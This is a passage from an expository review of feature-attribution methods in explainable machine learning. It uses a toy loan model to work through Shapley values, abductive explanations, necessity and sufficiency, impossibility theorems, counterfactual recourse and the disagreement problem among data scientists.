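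The parallel holds well for the algebra. The players in the Shapley formula don't have to be features. Once someone has defined $v(S)$ for sets of training examples or neurons, the formula, its guarantees, and the regression weights that turn a linear fit into Shapley values all still apply.

Removing a component presents one of the same difficulties as removing a feature, since both require a rule for what replaces the missing part. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, setting $h_2$ to zero raises the loan network's output from 1 to 2. Setting it to its average over all eight applicants, which is $\tfrac14$, raises the output to only $1\tfrac34$. Researchers also use random noise or values from other inputs, and each choice can give a component a different score.

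Unlike removing a feature or a neuron, leaving out a training example has an obvious meaning and needs no baseline, but it changes the model's weights. Removing a feature or a neuron usually means running the same trained model again, whereas removing an example means training a new model or estimating what training would have produced. A score for a past loan therefore describes how training shaped the model, while a score for $h_2$ describes how the trained model works. Shapley regression values are also about training, even though they score features, because they retrain the model for every subset of features.

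The paper itself identifies one technique, mask learning, that doesn't transfer well to training data. A mask is a list of numbers that sets how much of each feature or component to keep, and a method can learn it by adjusting those numbers while the trained model stays fixed. A mask over training data would need an entry for every example, and the method would have to learn it together with a model that hasn't been trained yet, which the paper considers infeasible.

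### Drawing the network itself

All of these analyses refer to parts of a network, and the usual formulas for those parts can be hard to read. A transformer multiplies arrays with several indices each, and it isn't always obvious which indices belong together. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws each array as a shape with one leg per index. A vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the arrays and summing over the shared index, so

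$$y_i = \sum_{j,k} V_{ij}\,W_{jk}\,x_k$$

becomes a row of three shapes with a single loose leg. The picture makes it clear that $V$ and $W$ could merge into one matrix without changing the result.

The notation comes from physics and has other names in other fields, including string diagrams. Taylor uses it to explain ways of splitting large arrays into simpler ones, then to draw the circuits of a transformer. One of these circuits is an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

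Tensor diagrams describe linear operations, so steps such as ReLU and softmax need additional symbols. The diagrams also don't specify what the parts of a network mean. A diagram of the loan network would show how $h_1$ and $h_2$ enter the output, but stating that together they represent security requires an alignment. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) applies the notation to models designed to be interpretable, in which some parts have a meaning from the start.

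## What distinctions disappear when different methods share a notation?

When a notation records only a list of attributions, two banks with different rules can look the same. Suppose a second bank replaces the loan model with a score,

$$s(a,b,c) = \tfrac23 a + \tfrac16 b + \tfrac16 c,$$

and approves anyone who scores at least $\tfrac12$. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$ and a zero baseline, the Shapley values of this score are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, the same as in the loan model. But the second bank approves everyone who has an income, while the first rejects $(1,0,0)$. An applicant who loses both the collateral and the guarantor would keep the loan at one bank and lose it at the other.

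### Contributions and guarantees

Part of this conflict comes from comparing different outputs. The Shapley values explain the second bank's score, while the guarantee concerns its decision. Applying the Shapley formula to the decision gives $(1,0,0)$, which does distinguish the two banks. So a notation needs to record which output the values explain.

But the conflict can remain even when both explanations concern the same decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave examples in which a feature that appears in no abductive explanation gets a larger Shapley value than a feature that appears in at least one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that functions with this conflict exist for every number of features from four up. Their value function averages the model's output over all ways of filling in the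 missing features, with every input equally likely.

One of their functions is the loan model in different notation. They explain the rejection of $(0,0,1)$, an applicant with only a guarantor. Having no income guarantees this rejection, so collateral and guarantor are irrelevant, yet both get non-zero Shapley values. The table shows this case and two others, with a story added to the last one.

| Model | Input and prediction | Minimal guarantees | Shapley values |
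|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | $(0,0,1)$, rejected | {income} | $(-\tfrac5{12},-\tfrac1{24},\tfrac1{12})$ |
| Switch that returns $x_2$ if $x_3=1$, and otherwise $x_1$ | $(1,1,1)$, output 1 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ | $(\tfrac18,\tfrac38,0)$ |
| Reminder, sent if the account is active and exactly one of three documents is missing | Active account with all three documents, no reminder | {all three documents} | About $-0.12$ for each document, $0.17$ for the active account |

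In the last row, the irrelevant feature has the largest value. Among all possible accounts, knowing that an account is active doubles the chance of a reminder, from $\tfrac3{16}$ to $\tfrac38$. That is true on average, but this customer has every document and wouldn't get a reminder whether or not the account is active. In the second row, the switch $x_3$ gets zero because its effects on different subsets cancel.

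Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds on how many functions have these conflicts. For the mildest conflict, in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value, the bound is about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions of four features, and this share shrinks quickly as features are added. They call the bounds loose, so the true number may be much higher, but the bounds don't measure how common the conflicts are in trained models.

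The conflict also arises with real-valued features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$. The model returns $x_1$ whenever $x_1$ is at least $\tfrac12$. Otherwise it returns $x_2+1$ if $x_2$ is at least $\tfrac12$, and $x_2-2$ if not. At $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output of 1, but the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12$ for $x_2$. The paper also gives a continuous model with the same problem.

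The Shapley formula computes an average contribution, so a defender can fairly reply that its result was never meant to be a guarantee. But Huang and Marques-Silva quote an influential early paper on the method, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. Given that claim, a user could easily take the guarantor's $\tfrac1{12}$ to mean that the guarantor made some difference to the rejected applicant.

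### A different value function

Is the fault in the Shapley formula or in what goes into it? *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that the formula counts sets of features that it shouldn't. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, instead keep the formula and change the value function:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

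They proved that a feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The three rows of the table become $(1,0,0)$, $(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$. The values for the approved loan applicant stay at $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, because zeros are the worst case for this model, so a set of features that secures approval when the other features are zero secures it whatever their values. The values for the second bank's decision are $(1,0,0)$.

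The Shapley values are identical for a contrastive question, where $v(S)$ is 1 when changing only the features in $S$ could alter the prediction. This follows from the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations.

The new scores lose some information the old ones had. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed towards or away from a decision. A set of features that secures the prediction in 99% of cases also counts the same as one that secures it in none.

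The new scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, where ordinary SHAP scores are tractable. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features has the same problem, because computing it would settle whether a feature is relevant, and deciding that is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers.

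*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) reduces the computation by checking guarantees against a sample. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches on those features gets the same prediction. This is fast, but a sparse sample makes guarantees too easy to find. If no sampled applicant has exactly the same income, for example, income alone passes. Allowing approximate matches helps, but someone then has to decide how close a match must be.

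They compared the resulting rankings with those from the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits. They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, but the results were more mixed. The 2026 overview reports average overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. The average was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, 0.05 on one with 85, and 0 on the digits. Low overlap shows that the choice of value function matters a lot in practice, but not which ranking is more useful.

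### Necessity and sufficiency as a bridge

A guarantee and an average can both come from one measure. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, start with a distribution over inputs, which they call the context, and a factor $c$, such as "has an income". They define

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{outcome}\mid c), \qquad \text{necessity} = P(c \mid \text{outcome}).$$

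If all eight loan applicants are equally likely, approval gives these values:

| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $\tfrac34$ | 1 |
| Guarantor | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| Income and collateral | 1 | $\tfrac23$ |

For a yes-or-no model, the value function of a removal-based method measures sufficiency, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to $S$ raises sufficiency. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features with sufficiency 1, at least when every input has nonzero probability. The Anchors method accepts an if-then rule when the rule's sufficiency passes a chosen threshold. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change with high sufficiency for the opposite outcome.

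The shared notation shows that some of these methods average the measure while others set a threshold for it. Watson and colleagues prefer a threshold because a Shapley value includes many subsets that no one would offer as an explanation. In their experiments on credit and spam data, the best feature set from their algorithm had higher sufficiency than the same number of top SHAP features, at every set size. This was almost inevitable, since their algorithm searches for high sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. The search also lists every subset of features, so it can't handle raw images.

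The word "necessity" has more than one meaning here. In the table, the necessity of a guarantor is $\tfrac23$ because two thirds of approved applicants have one. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, necessity is instead the fraction of approved applicants with a guarantor who would have been rejected without one. Two approved applicants have a guarantor, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and only the first would have been rejected without one, so the fraction is $\tfrac12$. Watson and colleagues can express both quantities, but they need a different context for the second.

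Mothilal and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency to connect attributions with counterfactual explanations. Watson and colleagues report that the paper builds on Joseph Halpern's definitions of both ideas to criticise popular methods, and that it proposes its own attribution measure. They object that this measure assumes that features are independent.

### The model and the world

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with a suppressor variable. Let $x_1$ be a signal plus noise, and let $x_2$ be the noise alone:

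$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The best predictor of the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers it exactly. For example, one microphone might record a speaker and passing traffic, while a second records only the traffic. The second recording contains no information about the speaker, but subtracting it from the first removes the traffic.

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are $(3,2)$. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a zero baseline all give $(3,-2)$. They agree only because the model is linear, so their agreement is not a reason to trust the result more.

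Conditional Shapley values have the same problem. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent normal variables with mean 0 and equal variance. We would predict 0 from $x_2$ alone and $\tfrac32$ from $x_1 = 3$ alone, since we would attribute half of $x_1$ to the signal. The Shapley values are therefore $(\tfrac54,-\tfrac14)$, and $x_2$ still gets a nonzero score because it helps to interpret $x_1$.

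Whether this is a mistake depends on what the person wants to know. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the second microphone failed should see a score for $x_2$, since the predictions would get worse, but a scientist looking for recordings that contain the speaker's voice should not. With medical measurements, such a score might lead the scientist to spend years studying $x_2$ as a marker of a disease that has no connection with it.

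Haufe and colleagues call for formal notions of correctness that people can check explanations against. One possible criterion is that a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the target. All the scores above would fail it. They would all pass a criterion that requires a non-zero score for any feature the model's output depends on. No method can satisfy both criteria here. The first also refers to the true signal, which doesn't appear in a formula that takes only a model, an input and a baseline.

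A related distinction is between one trained model and all the models that would have done equally well. Suppose a bank records income from both a payslip and a tax return, and the two figures nearly always match. One training run might produce a model that relies on the payslip, and the next a model that relies on the tax return. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. Here, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between runs. Using the same ranking for both models means either being wrong about one of them or leaving the two features tied. The core argument is four lines long and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

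### Describing a model and predicting what it will do

Someone who sees a positive attribution for income may conclude that more income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference can fail badly.

Suppose a model's score depends only on income, the baseline income is 0, and an applicant's income is 1. Two versions of the model both give the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 1, but at the applicant's income the score is rising in one version and falling in the other. Completeness requires the attribution to income to be $1-0=1$ in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a higher income would raise the score.

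The general theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Linear has a narrow meaning here: if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The user chooses an input, a feature, a small interval around that feature's value, and two ways the model might behave on the interval. The user then tries to tell from the attributions alone which behaviour the model has. Under two assumptions, every such test satisfies

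$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The two also add up to 1 if the test is a coin toss.

The first assumption is that the feature can take values beyond the interval and that the baseline puts some weight there. The second is that the possible models include ones that match the chosen behavior inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, which holds for reasonably large ReLU networks. As in the income example, the proof relies on changing the model far from the applicant, which can give the feature any attribution without affecting how the model behaves nearby.

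The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and two tasks in particular:

- **Recourse:** would raising a feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond to small changes in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The theorem is about what people can't infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey's survey wrongly summarises it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't cover linear models or yes-or-no features like those in the loan model.

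The proof also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when features depend on each other, because they aren't linear in this sense. In the earlier example of a copied feature that the model ignores, linearity requires the copy to get 0, but the conditional rule gave it $\tfrac14$. Conditional Shapley values may still be unsafe for these tasks.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem in the worst-case theorem also occurs in real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions for 20 inputs per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

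These results matter because people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That may be true, but the theorem shows that the Shapley values alone don't establish it.

They suggest querying the model directly instead. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries would detect this 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features at once, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions.

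### From a changed prediction to an action

An answer that is correct about the model may still be bad advice. Suppose the bank rejects an applicant who has collateral but no income or guarantor, $(0,1,0)$. A counterfactual explanation gives $(1,1,0)$, which implies that the applicant should find a job. The only job available is in another city, and moving there means selling the house that serves as collateral. The applicant ends up at $(1,0,0)$, and the bank rejects the loan again.

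Write $b(1)$ and $c(1)$ for the values that collateral and guarantor would take if the applicant got an income. The counterfactual explanation reports the first of these quantities, but the applicant needs the second:

$$f(1,b,c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(1,\,b(1),\,c(1)\big).$$

Working out the second requires a causal model of which of the applicant's features affect which others, and by how much. These relations must hold for this applicant, not just on average. The applicant must also be able to take the action, and the bank must still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies. None of this information is in $f$. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

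Data about other applicants can't supply the missing information without such assumptions. If most people with an income also have collateral, the conditional average given an income will be high. But that average doesn't show what would happen if this applicant gained an income, because it describes people who already have one.

The usual names make this easy to miss. The "interventional" rule for Shapley values changes the model's inputs, whereas a causal intervention changes something in the world and lets the consequences follow. Watson and colleagues point out that some researchers use "interventional" for a third kind of Shapley value, which draws the missing features from a causal model. "Counterfactual" is also ambiguous, since its usual sense in XAI isn't causal.

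They also show how much the causal assumptions can matter. For a 23-year-old man whom a credit model rejected, they compared changes to the application form with changes whose effects spread through an assumed causal model. The changes to the form included a shorter loan, and being 65 and owning a home. Those using the causal model included being 24, being female and renting.

The second list has lower costs because a change early in the causal chain brings other changes with it. But people can't act on a recommendation to be female, so someone must mark which features a person can change, as well as supply a causal model. The example used an illustrative causal model and set the threshold for sufficiency at zero. With that threshold, the comparison doesn't show that any of these changes would reliably lead to approval.

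### The pluralist objection

Explanatory pluralism is the view that different questions need different kinds of explanation. A loan applicant may ask how much the guarantor counted, which calls for a number; whether approval is certain without one, which calls for a guarantee; and what to do after a rejection, which calls for a plan. A pluralist can argue that if one notation covers all three, people will be more likely to use one in place of another, as seems to have happened in the cancer study when an average contribution was read as an effect.

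Proponents of a unified notation reply that a good language keeps the question as a parameter. The question field in Zhong's framework is the most explicit example, and Watson and colleagues do something similar with the context. Galhotra and colleagues had called non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency incorrect and misleading, but Watson and colleagues respond that people also commonly use both ideas in logical and probabilistic senses, so their framework allows all three.

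The reply works best when changing the parameter changes the calculation. In Watson and colleagues' framework, changing the context changes the number the formula returns, for example from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$ for the necessity of a guarantor. In Zhong's framework, changing "why" to "what if" changes only a label, and the analyst still has to choose an operation that answers the new question.

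A parameter also can't supply information that the language can't represent. An attribution formula computed only from $x_1-x_2$ and one pair of recordings can't determine whether $x_2$ contains the speaker's voice, even with a parameter for that question. If the language also includes the joint distribution of the recordings and the voice, it can express both the engineer's question, whether the model uses $x_2$ (it does), and the scientist's, whether $x_2$ contains the voice (it doesn't).

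## Have these frameworks changed how methods are chosen, built or reported?

A notation that includes the question being asked helps only if the people who run explanation methods use it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied what data scientists do when two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

### How data scientists settle disagreements

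They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They didn't count a difference in values alone, because 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods weren't directly comparable.

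Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a loan decision are income, debt and age, while another's are income, age and postcode. Both methods show income helping the applicant, but they give age opposite signs.

| Measure | Features that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | $\tfrac23$ |
| Rank agreement | In both lists, at the same position | $\tfrac13$ |
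| Sign agreement | In both lists, with the same sign | $\tfrac13$ |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists, with the same position and sign | $\tfrac13$ |

The other two measures compare how the methods rank features the user selects. One is the usual rank correlation, which runs from $-1$ to 1, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, news text and photographs. One of the tabular datasets, COMPAS, has seven features about criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement on the top five was higher, but two random sets of five features out of seven would overlap by 71% on average.

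The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed much less with each other. Han and colleagues' local-fit framework predicts this split between methods that use gradients alone and methods that multiply them by the input.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the correlations varied widely. On photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP across image patches and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across pixels.

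In a second study, 25 people, 12 of them from the first group, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model doesn't work as people expect.

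Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% who rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore 12 of 14 people.

### Can a framework help them choose?

Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation should achieve and then picking the method that achieves it best. Their example is Han and colleagues' framework, which compares how well methods fit the model in a chosen neighbourhood.

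Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for a user who already has two conflicting explanations. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their baselines and their rules for missing features. Next, the user measures each method's approximation error. The user should report a real disagreement only if the methods still conflict after these checks.

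Approximation error can be large. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME's rankings before and after converting a numerical feature, age, into a few ranges. The median rank correlation was at least 0.986, compared with 0.944 when LIME was run twice on the unchanged data with different random seeds. The runs before and after the conversion shared a seed, which somewhat favours the conversion, but the result shows that part of a conflict between LIME and another method may be noise.

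*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. But LIME's top feature, which recorded home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The two methods would therefore give a bank similar lists of relevant features but different answers about which feature mattered most.

Some disagreements come from the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports SHAP rankings for 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. The order of two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 flipped 48% of the time, almost as often as it would by chance. A better explanation method wouldn't remove this conflict.

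Measures of fidelity don't make it easy to choose a method either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many measures that users still don't know how to proceed. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranks lowest on another.

No one seems to have tested whether data scientists choose better explanation methods when given one of these frameworks. Such a test would be worth running because conflicting explanations cause problems. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), user studies have found that these explanations confuse people and reduce trust, and a dishonest organisation could pick whichever one best justifies an unfair decision.

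### Methods that came from a framework

Kernel SHAP is the clearest case of a framework producing a method that people use. Lundberg and Lee derived its weights from their theorem about additive explanations, and it was a favourite among participants in Krishna and colleagues' second study. Some chose it simply because it is common for tabular data, so its popularity doesn't show that it explains models better.

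Testing the untried combinations in Covert and colleagues' grid of removal methods mostly supported an existing design, at least on their gene task, where the best combination was close to SAGE.

Fumagalli and colleagues' framework led to a different kind of method. If attributions differ only because of interactions and dependence between features, they should agree wherever both are absent. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the possible inputs into regions with as little interaction or as little dependence as possible. It does this with a decision tree, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the average gap between two explanations.

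The loan model shows how this works. Suppose the three features are independent, half of all applicants have each, and missing values come from random applicants. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, three summaries disagree:

| Summary | All applicants | Applicants with income and collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to nothing | $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |
| Shapley value | $(\tfrac{11}{24},\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$ | $(0,0,0)$ |
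| Remove one feature | $(\tfrac12,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |

If we split the applicants by income and then by collateral, this applicant falls in a region where the bank approves everyone. Within that region, no feature makes a difference under any method. The explanation is now the description of the region, "has income and collateral", instead of the numbers. This description is one of the applicant's abductive explanations.

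Six earlier methods also worked with regions or clusters of inputs. Herbinger and colleagues found that five targeted interactions, one targeted dependence between features, and none covered explanations of how much a model's predictions vary. GRANITE fills these gaps and can also handle groups of features.

With three kinds of model and trees three levels deep, only 2–16% of the original disagreement remained on held-out bike rental data. That figure is relative to using no regions, not to the six earlier methods. The experiment measured only agreement, and two methods can agree on a misleading answer. Herbinger and colleagues add that when effects vary smoothly, GRANITE may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

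*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This can change the decisions being explained. For example, Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all agree on the second bank's linear score from the previous section, but that bank approves applicants whom the first one rejects. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) noted that user studies had yet to test explanations trained to agree. It suggested measuring how similar the existing explanations are and presenting similar ones together.

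### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey turned their five-choice taxonomy into a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. The table shows the checklist completed for the loan applicant's Shapley values, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$.

| What to report | Entry for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Loan polynomial, approval of $(1,1,1)$ |
| 2. Features and display | Income, collateral and guarantor, with signs and no rescaling |
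| 3. Baseline | $(0,0,0)$ |
| 4. Rule for missing features | Use the baseline value |
| 5. Path or sampling | All eight subsets |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, symmetry, linearity, zero for unused features |
| 7. Approximation and seeds | Exact calculation, no seed |
| 8. Sanity check | A different rule, "approve anyone with a guarantor", gives $(0,0,1)$ |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | The guarantor gets $\tfrac16$, but removing it changes nothing. For the neighbour $(1,1,0)$, the values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ |
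| 10. Known failure modes | The values don't give the effect of losing one feature |

Items 3 and 4 would show whether two papers that report "SHAP values" used the same rule for missing features. But no item records what the reader wants to know or which other methods the researchers tried, so someone could run six methods, report only the most convenient result and still complete the checklist.

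A completed checklist can still have gaps. One of Sarpong and Commey's two worked examples, which applies SHAP to a credit-risk model, gives a score for faithfulness but none for stability, although item 9 calls for both. It also does not report sampling error, even though it compares applicants with 1,000 reference rows drawn from the training data, and a different 1,000 could give slightly different SHAP values.

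The checklist dates from July 2026 and comes with a machine-readable version, which software could use to find missing entries. Someone would still have to repeat the calculation to detect false entries. Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, not a standard that the research community has ratified.

### What shared software leaves open

Software libraries are probably the most widely used common interface. Sarpong and Commey say that much of the field's experimental work relies on libraries such as Captum, SHAP, iNNvestigate and Quantus. These libraries let people run many methods with similar commands and get results in the same format, but someone still has to choose settings such as the baseline, which many gradient implementations set to zeros.

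The same command can then compute different quantities. Suppose a programmer rescales the loan features so that zero means the average applicant, as is common before training. The baseline is still zero in the code, but it now represents an applicant with a value of one half for income, collateral and guarantor. Integrated Gradients changes from $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ to $(\tfrac{11}{24},\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$. Readers couldn't tell which baseline was used if a paper reported only "zero baseline".

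Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus for computing faithfulness and stability scores. Sharing code makes it easier to repeat a test, but researchers still have to make choices, such as what replaces a deleted pixel. In Covert and colleagues' experiment, the choice of replacement determined which explanation scored best.

A shared notation can omit the same settings. DFKI's VXAI website, which covers metrics for evaluating explanations, uses the *XAI Handbook*'s terms and adds its own symbols. In its notation, the explanandum is $(\theta,x,y)$ (the model, input and label) and the explanans is $e_{\theta,x,y}$. Neither symbol includes a baseline, so two explanations that differ only in their baselines would be written the same way.

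### Who has taken the frameworks up?

Much of the follow-up work involves the original researchers or their colleagues. Researchers at DFKI wrote the *XAI Handbook*, Fumagalli and Muschalik also worked on GRANITE, and Han and Lakkaraju worked on both the disagreement study and the local-fit framework. These projects show that a framework can guide its own developers, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders find it useful.

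Citation counts are also a poor measure of how much a framework is used. In early 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed two citations of Wormald and colleagues' paper on the Qi-Framework. This suggests that few researchers had built on it, though companies may use a framework without publishing. Researchers can cite a result without using or even understanding it. Sarpong and Commey's survey, for example, cites Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem but misstates it.
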